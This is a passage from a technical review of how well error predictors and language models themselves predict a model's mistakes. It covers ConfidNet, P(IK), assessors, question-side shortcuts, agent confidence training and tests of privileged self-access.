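Between these limits the answer could be right or wrong. A true-class probability of 0.4 gives a right answer if the rest is spread thinly over many classes, but a wrong one if another class has 0.5. On CIFAR-10, Corbière and colleagues found that right and wrong answers overlapped very little on this measure. They suggest this is because modern networks are overconfident and rarely spread their probability evenly.

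The true class of a new image is unknown, so ConfidNet has to predict the probability the classifier assigns to that class. It has five layers and outputs a single number between 0 and 1. During training, the classifier stays frozen, and ConfidNet learns to minimise the squared difference between its output and the probability the classifier gave the correct label.

Because ConfidNet is trained with a squared-error loss, a perfect version would output the average true-class probability for similar inputs. In type B from the earlier example, label 1 is correct 95% of the time but the model answers 0. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9, the true-class probability is 0.1 in 95% of cases and 0.9 in the other 5%, which averages 0.14. ConfidNet would therefore flag the answer, although the classifier's own confidence is 0.9. The answer's actual probability of being right is 0.05,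 not 0.14, so ConfidNet's output is better suited to ranking cases than to estimating the chance of an error.

#### Why the encoder has to be copied

ConfidNet is trained in two stages. The first stage trains only ConfidNet's own layers, which read features from the classifier's frozen encoder. The second stage also adjusts the encoder so that its features become more useful for spotting errors.

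Adjusting the classifier's own encoder would change the classifier's answers, because its last layers read the same features. ConfidNet would then be predicting the mistakes of an earlier version of the classifier. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020) therefore describes copying the encoder for ConfidNet and adjusting only the copy. To keep the copy from drifting too far from the original, the method also lowers the learning rate and switches off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training.

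After the second stage, ConfidNet processes the image through its own encoder, which began as a copy of the base model's, and no longer reads the base model's activations. The benefit of this step varied by dataset. Corbière and colleagues measured performance by AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a score flags most of the errors without flagging many correct answers. On handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), the classifier's highest probability scored 35.05%, ConfidNet with the frozen encoder scored 43.94%, and adjusting the copy raised this to 45.89%. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of small photographs in 100 classes, the figures were 71.99%, 72.68% and 73.68%, so adjusting the copy improved the score more than using the frozen encoder had.

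#### How large the gains were

In 2019, Corbière and colleagues reported that ConfidNet beat the highest class probability on all six combinations of dataset and network they tried. On CIFAR-10, AUPR rose from 45.36% to 49.94%. AUROC rose only from 0.915 to 0.921, because the classifier's own confidence already ranked most pairs of right and wrong answers correctly.

The 2020 paper repeated the image classification experiments five times and averaged the results. ConfidNet still led on AUPR and AUROC throughout, but one of its gains shrank. For a simple network on MNIST, it had originally improved AUPR by about 20 points, from 37.70% to 57.37%. In the averaged results, the improvement was about 12 points, from 47.25% to 59.72%. On CIFAR-100, a method that runs the classifier many times with dropout and averages the answers beat ConfidNet on one measure of the trade-off between errors and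 rejections.

Error predictors are hard to train when the classifier makes few mistakes. ConfidNet learns from the same images as the classifier, and a good classifier gets nearly all of them right. Holding out 10% of the data to train ConfidNet didn't help on MNIST. AUPR for the simple network fell from 57.34% to 33.41%, because the held-out set contained no more errors than the full training set. Holding out data helped very slightly on CIFAR-100, where the classifier was right on 95.56% of its training images but only 65.96% of the held-out ones.

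The shortage also explains part of the advantage of the true-class probability. A right-or-wrong label treats narrow and easy successes the same, whereas the true-class probability might be 0.55 for a narrow success and 0.99 for an easy one, so ConfidNet can learn from the narrow ones. On CIFAR-10, training on the true-class probability gave an AUPR of 49.94%, compared with 47.95% for right-or-wrong labels.

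ConfidNet's results date from a period of small images and modest networks. Researchers still use its basic method, training a small predictor on the activations of a frozen base model, when they fit probes to language models.

### Shared weights: the P(IK) head

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic built the predictor into the network whose answers it evaluates. They added a "value head", a small extra output, to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. It converts the network's state at the end of a question, before the network has written any answer, into a number between 0 and 1. They called this number P(IK), for the probability that "I know" the answer.

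#### Thirty answers per question

Kadavath and colleagues made the training labels from the model's own attempts at TriviaQA, a large set of quiz questions. For each question, they first showed the model ten others with answers, so that it would reply in the right format, and then sampled 30 answers. They drew each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question could get several different answers. They then marked each answer by comparing it with the correct text.

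If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the training data received 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 copies with the label "I don't know". For a prediction *p*, the total loss on that question is

−20 log *p* − 10 log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* = 20/30. The copies therefore act as a soft label of 0.67, and the head learns to predict a success rate instead of a verdict.

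A model's success rate on a question doesn't quite measure whether it knows the answer. For example, a model asked for a composite (non-prime) number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked a number in that range at random. Kadavath and colleagues credit this example to Owain Evans, an AI researcher.

During training, the error signal entered through the head at the last token of the question (a token is a word or part of a word) and adjusted the entire network. This difference from ConfidNet matters for self-models because the 30 answers already existed by then, so the labels describe the model as it was before the adjustment. If a developer uses the adjusted network to answer questions, some answers may change, and the head's predictions would describe a slightly earlier version of the model. If the developer keeps the original network for answering, the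 predictions still describe the network that answers, but they come from a second network that began as a copy. A predictor that shares weights with the model it describes is therefore hard to match exactly to that model, unless training leaves the shared weights frozen.

#### Generalisation to new tasks

Kadavath and colleagues trained one version of the 52-billion-parameter model on trivia alone, and another on trivia, arithmetic, writing Python functions and LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. They tested both versions on those tasks and on GSM8K, math word problems that neither version had trained on. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. Lower is better, and always predicting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

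| Test | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Trivia training transferred well to arithmetic but poorly to LAMBADA, where the AUROC of 0.606 was not far above chance. The Brier score on LAMBADA was worse than that of a constant 0.5 because the head gave low predictions to almost every passage. On arithmetic, the trivia-trained head ranked problems by difficulty almost correctly, but its probabilities were badly calibrated until it had trained on arithmetic too. The improvement on GSM8K, from 0.624 to 0.752, is the best evidence in the table that varied training helps on unfamiliar tasks,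 though the head was still less reliable there than on any task it had trained on.

The head also responded to information in the prompt. In one example, P(IK) for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013 rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Average P(IK) on TriviaQA also rose when the questions came with relevant articles, more so for short articles than long ones. On the mathematical problems, longer correct hints generally raised P(IK), misleading hints raised it less, and hints meant for a different problem lowered it.

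A fixed list of weak subjects couldn't produce these changes, because the question stays the same while the prediction changes. But an article that contains the answer makes a question easier for any competent reader, so the changes don't show that the head uses information specific to its own network. Kadavath and colleagues tested that separately with two differently pretrained models.

#### Judging an answer after writing it

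The same paper describes a way to predict errors that needs no training. The model writes an answer, then receives the question and answer together and labels the answer true or false. P(True) is the probability it assigns to "true". The predictions improved when the prompt included several of the model's other attempts at the same question, though the benefit was smaller for long answers such as computer programs.

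P(True) looks more like self-assessment than P(IK) does, since the model is judging its own words. But Kadavath and colleagues point out that a language model typically has no explicit way to tell whether it wrote the text it is judging. Their models were also better at judging answers from smaller models than their own answers, perhaps because a model tends to make mistakes that it also rates as plausible.

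These experiments used pretrained models that had not been further trained as assistants, and Kadavath and colleagues warned that some of the methods might work less well after that training. Later researchers have extended confidence training to agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. They have also built generalized correctness models, which are separate from the models they assess and learn from the records of many different models.

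### Input only: assessors

An assessor predicts how well another system will do on a particular input, usually before that system has run. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, trace the idea to a 2022 paper by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues and contrast assessors with verifiers, which check an output after it exists. Assessors are trained on test results, each consisting of a description of the input, a description of the system that attempted it (its size, for example) and the score. One assessor can therefore learn from many systems, and an outside auditor can build one without the developer's help.

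The scale used to record errors affects what an assessor learns. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues consider a model that estimates households' energy use and an assessor that predicts the size of its errors. The model will make enormous errors on a few households for reasons that nobody could foresee, and an assessor trained on squared errors will be fitted mostly to those households. One alternative is a logistic scale, which gives an error of average size the value 0.5 and levels off at 1. If the average error is 10 units, errors of 10, 20 and 100 units become 0.5, 0.8 and almost exactly 1, whereas their squares would be 100, 400 and 10,000. After training, the developer converts the assessor's predictions back to the original units.

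In tests on twenty regression and classification problems, training on the logistic scale helped even when the aim was to predict absolute or squared errors. Recording whether the model had guessed too high or too low gives the assessor more information, but it was not generally better than recording only the size of the error.

#### PredictaBoard

Early assessors for language models gave encouraging results. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 experiment in which small language models predicted larger ones' results well enough to almost halve errors and computing costs on certain tasks. It also cites 2024 work in which assessors predicted language models' success on more than 100 tasks better than the models' own confidence did. These results were hard to compare because researchers had tested their methods on different models and tasks. PredictaBoard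 introduced a common test.

The benchmark contains the recorded results of 41 language models on 11,383 difficult exam questions from MMLU-Pro, and of 38 of these models on 5,761 difficult reasoning questions from BIG-Bench Hard. Its rules forbid assessors from using the language model's answers. This makes it possible to avoid running the model where it is likely to fail, and it prevents a persuasive wrong answer from misleading the assessor. Assessors may read the model's activations on the question, but the ones that Pacchiardi and colleagues built use only the question's text. They combined four ways of converting a question into a list of numbers with three standard classifiers, which gave 12 assessors for each model and 492 model-assessor pairs in all.

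Most pairs were close to chance, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. The assessors did even worse when trained on MMLU-Pro and tested on BIG-Bench Hard. Small language models trained as assessors were not competitive with the simpler methods.

These results are weaker than the 0.864 that Kadavath and colleagues reported on trivia, but the studies used different questions, models and ways of labelling success. The P(IK) predictor was also a 52-billion-parameter network, while most of PredictaBoard's assessors were small classifiers reading a numerical summary of the text. The benchmark shows that such summaries are of little use for predicting which exam questions a language model will get wrong, but not that external predictors have to be weak.

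Pacchiardi and colleagues measure what share of cases a language model and its assessor can keep as a pair while holding the error rate within a limit. They don't rank assessors by accuracy alone, because a language model that always failed would be perfectly predictable. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, the base model kept 800 and got 2.5% of them wrong, so the pair could keep at least 80% of cases at a limit of 2.5%. On MMLU-Pro, where the best language model was right 75% of the time, the leading pairs kept a good share of the questions at a limit of 20%. The share dropped sharply at a limit of 10%, and was close to zero for every pair at limits below 5%.

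#### General scales

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) replaced the numerical summaries of text with descriptions that people can understand. They wrote 18 rubrics that rate a question's demands from 0 for none to 5 or more. Some rate the reasoning abilities a question requires, some rate the subject knowledge, and two rate features that make it harder without requiring more ability, such as how much work it bundles together. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

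In one example, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Running a language model on the rated questions produces a profile of its abilities on the same scales. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales would probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2.

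To predict performance, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor for each of 15 language models on the demand ratings and the model's record of success. They report that these assessors beat ones based on text summaries or on language models trained for the purpose, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. The comparison may be a weak one, since text summaries transferred poorly in PredictaBoard. Part of the assessors' success also comes from the format of the questions. They also receive a rating for how hard each question is to guess, and any model has a 25% chance of guessing the right answer to a multiple-choice question with four options.

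The ratings describe the question, so they are the same for every model. The assessor's only model-specific information is the model's record of successes and failures. This kind of assessor still gives a fairly explicit account of what the model can and cannot do, but the model itself does not contain or use that account.

### Access, timing and changes to the base model

The earlier a predictor runs, the more computation it can save. An assessor can divert a case before the base model runs. A P(IK) head needs the network to process the question, but it can still save the computation of generating a long answer. CoDoC and ConfidNet require the base model's full computation on every case, and ConfidNet's copied encoder adds a second pass through most of a network.

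| Design | What it reads | When it runs | Does its training alter the base model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDoC | The base model's score | After the base model, before any clinician | No |
| ConfidNet, frozen encoder | The base model's activations | Alongside the answer, without reading it | No |
| ConfidNet, copied encoder | The image, through its own adjusted copy of the encoder | Alongside the answer, without reading it | No |
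| P(IK) head | The question and any supplied material, through the network's own layers | Before the answer | Yes, throughout the network, unless the developer keeps the original for answering |
| P(True) | The question and a proposed answer | After the answer | It needs no training |
| Assessor | The input, sometimes with a description of the base model | Before the base model | No |

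## Do error predictors learn about the model or about the question?

Some questions are hard for almost every model. A predictor that recognises them can score well without learning anything specific about the model whose errors it predicts.

Suppose two language models answer the same 100 questions. Both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 20. On the other 20, only one model is right, and each model is right on 10 of them. A predictor that can judge only how hard a question is in general gives the first 60 a high score, the next 20 a low score, and the last 20 the same score in between. Its AUROC is 0.98 for either model, but 0.5 on the last 20, which are the only questions where it matters which model is answering.

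Shared difficulty of this kind could partly explain most of the results reported so far. For example, the P(IK) head could have succeeded on trivia either by reading its own network's knowledge or by learning to recognise obscure questions.

### Cues in the question

Language models often give false answers, known as hallucinations, to questions they lack the knowledge for. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, examined predictors that try to foresee such answers before the model writes them. They found several cues in the standard test questions that give away the likely result:

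- **Subject.** On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, Llama-3-8B (a language model from Meta) was nearly always right in some subject areas and nearly always wrong in others.
- **Format.** On Mintaka, another set of factual questions, the same model got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of those with numerical answers.
- **Incomplete answer keys.** One ParaRel question asks which field Daniel Bernoulli worked in. The key accepts only physics, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A predictor trained on such marks learns to expect failure whenever a question asks about someone's field of work.
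- **Questions without a stable answer.** The answer to "How old is Barack Obama?" changes every year, and "What is a happy life?" has no agreed answer.

The last kind of cue affects the SelfAware test set, which is meant to measure whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge. The set labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable, however much a model knows about mountains. Sorting such questions correctly takes reading comprehension, and the right label is the same for every model.

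To measure how well these cues alone predict errors, Seo and colleagues trained two predictors on the same record of Llama-3-8B's right and wrong answers. One, a probe, read Llama's activations after it had processed the question. The other read only a numerical summary of the question from Sentence-BERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters. An encoder of that size can represent a question's subject and format but holds little factual knowledge, and it has no access to Llama's activations. The second predictor's AUROC therefore estimates how well the question alone predicts Llama's errors. Seo and colleagues attribute the probe's higher AUROC to information about the model.

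The table gives the results for ParaRel and for Explain, a set of requests to describe a named subject. In the rows marked "new subjects", the test questions came from areas absent from the training data. The last column uses unrounded figures.

| Test | Probe on activations | Question-only predictor | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar subjects | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 |
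| Explain, familiar subjects | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.067 |

On familiar ParaRel subjects, a predictor without access to Llama's activations scored within 0.062 of a probe that used them. Both did worse on new subjects, which suggests that the probe had also relied on recognising subjects. The probe's advantage there was double what it had been on ParaRel but less than half what it had been on Explain, so removing the subject cue doesn't reliably reveal information about the model.

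On ParaRel, a simpler signal held up better on new subjects. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and computed a confidence score from the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. The score's AUROC was only 0.692 on familiar subjects, far below the probe's, but it reached 0.731 on new subjects and beat the probe. A single number can encode little about a question's subject, so it gives a predictor less opportunity to learn the subject cue. On Explain, the probe did better than the confidence score even on new subjects.

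The subtraction in the last column is a rough measure. When a question-only predictor already scores 0.826, another predictor can't beat it by much. The small encoder may also miss features of the question that a larger network picks up, such as how obscure a person is, and the subtraction would then count those features as information about the model.

The question-only predictor can also learn about the model, because it was trained on Llama's own record. If it has found that Llama is weak on history, it has learned something about Llama. Seo and colleagues count this as a shortcut. They give the example of a model that is weak on history but knows about Abraham Lincoln, where a predictor relying on the subject would wrongly expect the model to fail. The example shows that the information is coarse, but it is still information about the model.

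### Ranking tasks and ranking attempts

One way around the difficulty is to compare a model's attempts at the same question. If the model succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, recognising the question isn't enough to distinguish the successes from the failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) makes this comparison for agents that work through a task in many steps.

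The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from Alibaba. It worked in three text environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), TextWorld (adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). At every step it wrote an action and a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the whole episode would succeed. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for confidence that matched the outcome. If *c* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and *Y* is 1 if the episode succeeded and 0 if it failed, the Brier reward is

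1 − (*c* − *Y*)².

If the agent has a probability *p* of succeeding in an episode and states confidence *c*, its average reward is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)². Only the last term depends on *c*, and it is zero when *c* = *p*, so the agent does best by stating its true probability of success. If that probability is 0.3, stating 0.3 gives an average reward of 0.79, and stating 0.9 gives 0.43.

Hathidara first trained on recorded episodes. The AUROC of the agent's confidence rose from 0.517 to 0.681 on ALFWorld, from 0.578 to 0.722 on TextWorld and from 0.462 to 0.850 on WebShop. As a control, a formula that used only the number of steps taken so far and the length of the agent's output scored 0.787 on ALFWorld, 0.855 on TextWorld and 0.799 on WebShop. It beat the trained confidence in the first two environments and came close in the third.

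Such a crude formula works because failed episodes last longer. In live ALFWorld runs, the untrained agent succeeded in 20% of its episodes, but only 5.7% of all steps came from those episodes, which implies that failures ran about four times as long. A late step is therefore probably part of a failure, whatever the agent is doing. Training did add some predictive signal beyond length. After Hathidara statistically removed the influence of step number and output length, the trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, while the untrained confidence was close to chance.

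In the second experiment, the agent trained on its own live attempts in ALFWorld, with four variants of the reward. The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 with all four. But the agent's average confidence also fell, from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Hathidara attributes much of the improvement to the agent learning how rarely it succeeds, which doesn't help to separate successes from failures.

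The AUROC over the first three steps of each episode is more informative, because step number doesn't help prediction there. It rose from 0.689 before training to between 0.737 and 0.790 after. A control agent, rewarded only for writing its confidence in the right format, reached 0.708. The gain has practical value, since the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence led to success 56% to 66% of the time, up from 49% before training.

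An early-step AUROC can still mix the ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones with the ability to tell which attempts at a given task will succeed. Suppose an agent makes six attempts at each of two tasks and succeeds five times on the first and once on the second. If it states an 80% chance of success on every attempt at the first task and 20% on every attempt at the second, its AUROC over all 12 attempts is 0.83. Within each task its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives every attempt the same number.

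Hathidara's trained agent behaved much like this. Its ability to rank tasks was already good, with an AUROC of 0.825, and rose to between 0.848 and 0.897, although only one of the four gains was statistically clear. The main change was that the ranking appeared earlier. At the first step, before the agent had received any response to its actions, the AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. For attempts at the same task, the AUROC over the first three steps was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterwards, with no clear gain under any of the rewards. These comparisons used 7 to 13 tasks, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

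In TextWorld, training improved the ranking of attempts at the same task by 0.07 AUROC over the first three steps, but this only raised it from slightly below chance to chance. The trained agent's AUROC was 0.506, and the format-only control scored 0.517.

Ranking attempts at the same task by their likely success is more relevant to self-monitoring than ranking different tasks. Anyone with a list of the agent's past success rates could rank the tasks without observing the agent. Attempts at the same task share the agent, the instructions and the starting point, so a predictor can separate them only by using what happens during each attempt. Self-monitoring ordinarily means keeping track of how the present attempt is going.

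Even if an agent could judge its own attempts accurately, that would not prove it has special access to its own state, because an observer can follow the attempts too. In *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), the small model Qwen3.5-9B made 32 attempts at each of 100 tasks that involve running commands in a computer terminal. An attempt picked at random succeeded 42.0% of the time. When Qwen3.5-9B read its own finished attempts and picked the most promising, its pick succeeded 54.2% of the time. When GLM-5.2, a stronger model, picked from the same attempts, its pick succeeded 64.6% of the time.

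### Confidence in answers that are always wrong

Asking the same question repeatedly also lets researchers test what a model's judgement responds to when correctness doesn't vary. In psychology, the feeling of knowing is a person's sense, before answering a question, that they can answer it. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, use the term for a measurable quantity and make no claim about experience. They ask a model whether it can answer a question correctly, then divide its probability of "yes" by its combined probability of "yes" and "no".

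Fu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B model to make this judgement, then sampled 16 answers from it to each of 5,000 trivia questions and kept the 1,149 questions on which all 16 were wrong. A judgement that tracked the model's chance of success would be near zero on all of these, but the model's judgement rose with the consistency of its wrong answers. It averaged 0.41 where the most frequent answer made up less than about a fifth of the sample and 0.81 where it made up more than four fifths, though only 31 questions were in the latter group. The overall correlation between consistency and judgement was modest, at 0.24.

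So the judgement does carry information about the model's own answers, because how often a model repeats itself is a fact about that model, but this fact is a poor guide to errors on these questions. Consistency usually goes with correctness, so a predictor that has learned to detect consistency will do well on average and fail where the model consistently gives the same wrong answer. The consistency may also come partly from the question, since a popular misconception would lead many models to the same wrong answer. Fu and colleagues ran no untrained model for comparison, so their training may have created the sensitivity to consistency or only preserved it.

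Changing the words before the question shifted the judgement even when the model's accuracy hardly changed. Fu and colleagues used 1,460 questions and removed any added text that contained the answer.

| Text before the question | Average judgement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 0.408 |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 0.424 |
| Related words | 0.674 | 0.478 |
| Related but false sentences | 0.772 | 0.397 |

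Unrelated words cut the judgement by more than two thirds while accuracy rose slightly. False statements on the right topic produced the highest judgement and the lowest accuracy. This pattern resembles the psychologist Asher Koriat's account of the feeling of knowing, which Fu and colleagues cite as their motivation. Koriat proposes that people infer that they know something from how much comes to mind, rather than by inspecting their memory directly.

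Fu and colleagues trained seven language models on new facts and then asked them again which questions they could answer. Accuracy rose in all seven, but the AUROC of these judgements fell in six. In the worst case, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 39% to 51% correct while its AUROC dropped from 0.739 to 0.519. Retraining the judgements afterwards restored their AUROC. If the judgements had depended on the model's current knowledge, they should have adjusted to the new facts without separate training.

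### Self-estimates without special training

Models can also describe themselves without being trained to, and these descriptions have the same weakness. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether such descriptions fit the model that gives them better than they fit other models. The paper evaluated 12 models on nine sets of behavioural tests that measure, for example, how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. Each model then predicted its own rates in different situations, and the paper correlated the predicted rates with the measured ones.

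When models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. When they saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24. But it was about as high, at 0.28, when a model saw the same questions and predicted how "capable AI agents in general" would behave. In the most direct test, Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's predictions with the measured behaviour of every model. The predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of the others.

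Most of these tests concern conduct, but one measures accuracy in different exam subjects. On that test, a given model's results had a correlation of 0.83 with the average results of the other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to the model, compared with about 97% on some tests of how agents follow policies. Largely the same subjects were hard for every model, so a model's subject averages contained little self-knowledge for it to learn. Models may well differ more on individual questions than on subject averages.

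Mentioning the model itself did consistently make the predictions more favourable. Models predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour and higher scores on the accuracy test for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Current agents also overestimate their chances of success. Suvarna and colleagues gave GLM-5.2, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B (Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal work) the description of each task and asked them to estimate their probability of success before starting. On the 100 terminal tasks, the average estimate was above the actual success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of 89 tasks, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. All three models lowered their estimates for the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

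Two tasks from the harder set show how such estimates can be right or wrong about the particular model. On the first, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none, so the estimate was close only for GLM-5.2. On the second, GLM-5.2 estimated 96% and succeeded 29 times, while Qwen3.5-9B estimated 18% and succeeded once. A generic judgement of difficulty would not explain why the estimates on the second task differ in the right direction.

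Underconfidence is easier to find in somewhat older models. In Fu and colleagues' measurements before any training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model judged that it could not answer 68% of the questions it got right. Llama-3.1-8B was overconfident, judging that it could answer 81% of the questions it got wrong.

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three of the strongest agents of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, how long tasks would take them. The forecasts were mostly too high, whereas people usually underestimate. The agents misjudged their speed, but this doesn't show that they underestimate their chances of success.

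The same experiments also suggest where such estimates come from. After finishing, the agents estimated how long they had worked. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the time cues from the record of the work, the typical error grew fivefold for Sol, 2.5-fold for Astra and 1.9-fold for Fable, mostly on short questions. The agents had estimated their running time largely from evidence that any reader of the record could have used.

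### Knowledge of a particular model

An error predictor's accuracy counts as knowledge of a particular model only if the predictor is right about the cases where that model differs from others. In the example with two models and 100 questions, these are the 20 questions that only one model answers correctly. Such cases also include easy inputs that the model gets wrong, like type B in the earlier example with three input types.

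A suitable baseline is a question-only predictor trained on the records of other models. It captures difficulty shared across models, badly written questions and easy formats, so any improvement over it is specific to the model being predicted. A predictor can beat this baseline without access to the model's internals, for example by learning from past results that the model fails on a certain type of question. It has then learned about the model, as a teacher learns which topics a student finds hard.

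Seo and colleagues set a stricter baseline by training a question-only predictor on the record of the model it was predicting. Beating it requires more than a list of the model's weak subjects, such as predicting that a model weak on history can still answer a question about Lincoln. But beating the baseline means little if the baseline is a much weaker network than the predictor, since the stronger network may simply represent the questions better.

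Two further tests check more directly whether a predictor responds to the model's present state or has only memorised its past results, which neither baseline shows. The first is to ask the model the same question many times and see whether the predictor can separate the right answers from the wrong ones. The second is to change the model and see whether the predictions change on the questions where its answers changed.

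Fu and colleagues ran a version of the second test. They trained a Qwen2.5-7B model on three successive batches of facts, but didn't retrain its judgement of whether it could answer a question after the first batch. The AUROC on 1,000 other questions fell only from 0.798 to 0.754. But among the questions that the updated model got wrong, the share it judged it could answer rose from 46% to 75%. When they retrained the judgement after each batch, the AUROC stayed at about 0.80 and that share fell to about 20%.

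## Can a separate network predict a model's errors as well as the model itself?

Researchers get a fairer baseline than a small question-only predictor by giving the outside predictor a network of similar ability and the same record of the model's right and wrong answers. If the model still predicts its own errors better, its network probably contains information that the outside network can't recover.

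### Privileged access

In philosophy, people have privileged access to their own minds if they can know their thoughts in a way that nobody else can. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test for AI systems. Under its definition, a system introspects if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could by any process that uses the same amount of computation or less.

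The definition responds to a weaker one from Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan, who count a model as introspecting whenever it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the description. Song and colleagues object with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, and the person then wakes up, reads the thermometer and reports a fever. The fever has caused an accurate report, but anyone else could have read the same thermometer.

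Song and colleagues also tested four language models from OpenAI and Google on a different kind of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Each model wrote a sentence and judged whether its own setting was high or low. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always answered "high" if they had been asked for a crazy sentence and "low" if they had been asked for a factual one. They judged their own sentences no more accurately than other models' sentences, and did no better than chance on either.

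The definition's limit on computation matters because, without it, an outsider with a copy of a program could always run it and watch, so no program could have privileged access. For the same reason, a much larger outside network that predicts better doesn't disprove privileged access.

However, the definition leaves open whether the base model's own run counts towards the compute used. A probe adds only a small calculation to a run that happens anyway. If only that calculation counts, a separate network with the same compute must be tiny, but if the whole run counts, it can be as large as the base model. Most experiments on error prediction allow the larger network.

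### Testing in both directions

Suppose a developer has two models, A and B, and trains a copy of each on A's record to predict A's errors. If the copy of A does better on new questions, A may have privileged access to its own competence, or it may just be the better network for this kind of prediction.

To check whether A is simply the better predictor, the developer repeats the test with B's record. If so, A will also beat B at predicting B's errors. Suppose A and B have AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.78 on A's errors, and 0.74 and 0.72 on B's. Their average AUROC is 0.76 both when the models predict their own errors and when they predict each other's. The self-advantage is the difference between these averages, which is zero here. Averaging cancels any constant difference in skill between the networks and any difference in how predictable the two records are.

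### Two models with different pretraining

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues ran this kind of test on P(IK), a model's estimate of whether it knows the answer to a question, made before it answers. They used two 12-billion-parameter language models with the same architecture. Model A had been pretrained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and model B on one copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then trained each model to predict its own success on TriviaQA.

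The models succeeded and failed on many of the same questions, so Kadavath and colleagues looked at the 650 test questions that only A got right and the 826 that only B got right.

| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Average P(IK) from A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Average P(IK) from B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher scores to the questions that it alone could answer, so P(IK) carries some information about the particular model. But the difference is only about 0.06, and each model's average score was below 0.5 even on the questions it got right. The comparison doesn't show privileged access, because each model was trained on its own record. An outside network trained on that model's record might make the same distinction.

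Kadavath and colleagues therefore trained four predictors, one for each combination of starting network and record.

| Predictor started from | AUROC on A's record | AUROC on B's record |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

Starting from the model itself helped on B's record but made no difference on A's. The average AUROC was 0.868 for self-prediction and 0.855 for cross-prediction, a self-advantage of 0.013. This pattern would arise if each model had a self-advantage of 0.013 and B were also the better predictor by about the same amount, because the two effects would cancel on A's record and add up on B's.

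Kadavath and colleagues called the results mixed but encouraging, and found much the same using only the questions on which the models differed. The evidence comes from one pair of models, without error bars. The models were also unusually similar, since B's pretraining data included all of A's. An outside network this similar to the base model may recover information that a less similar one would miss.

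### Predicting simple behaviour

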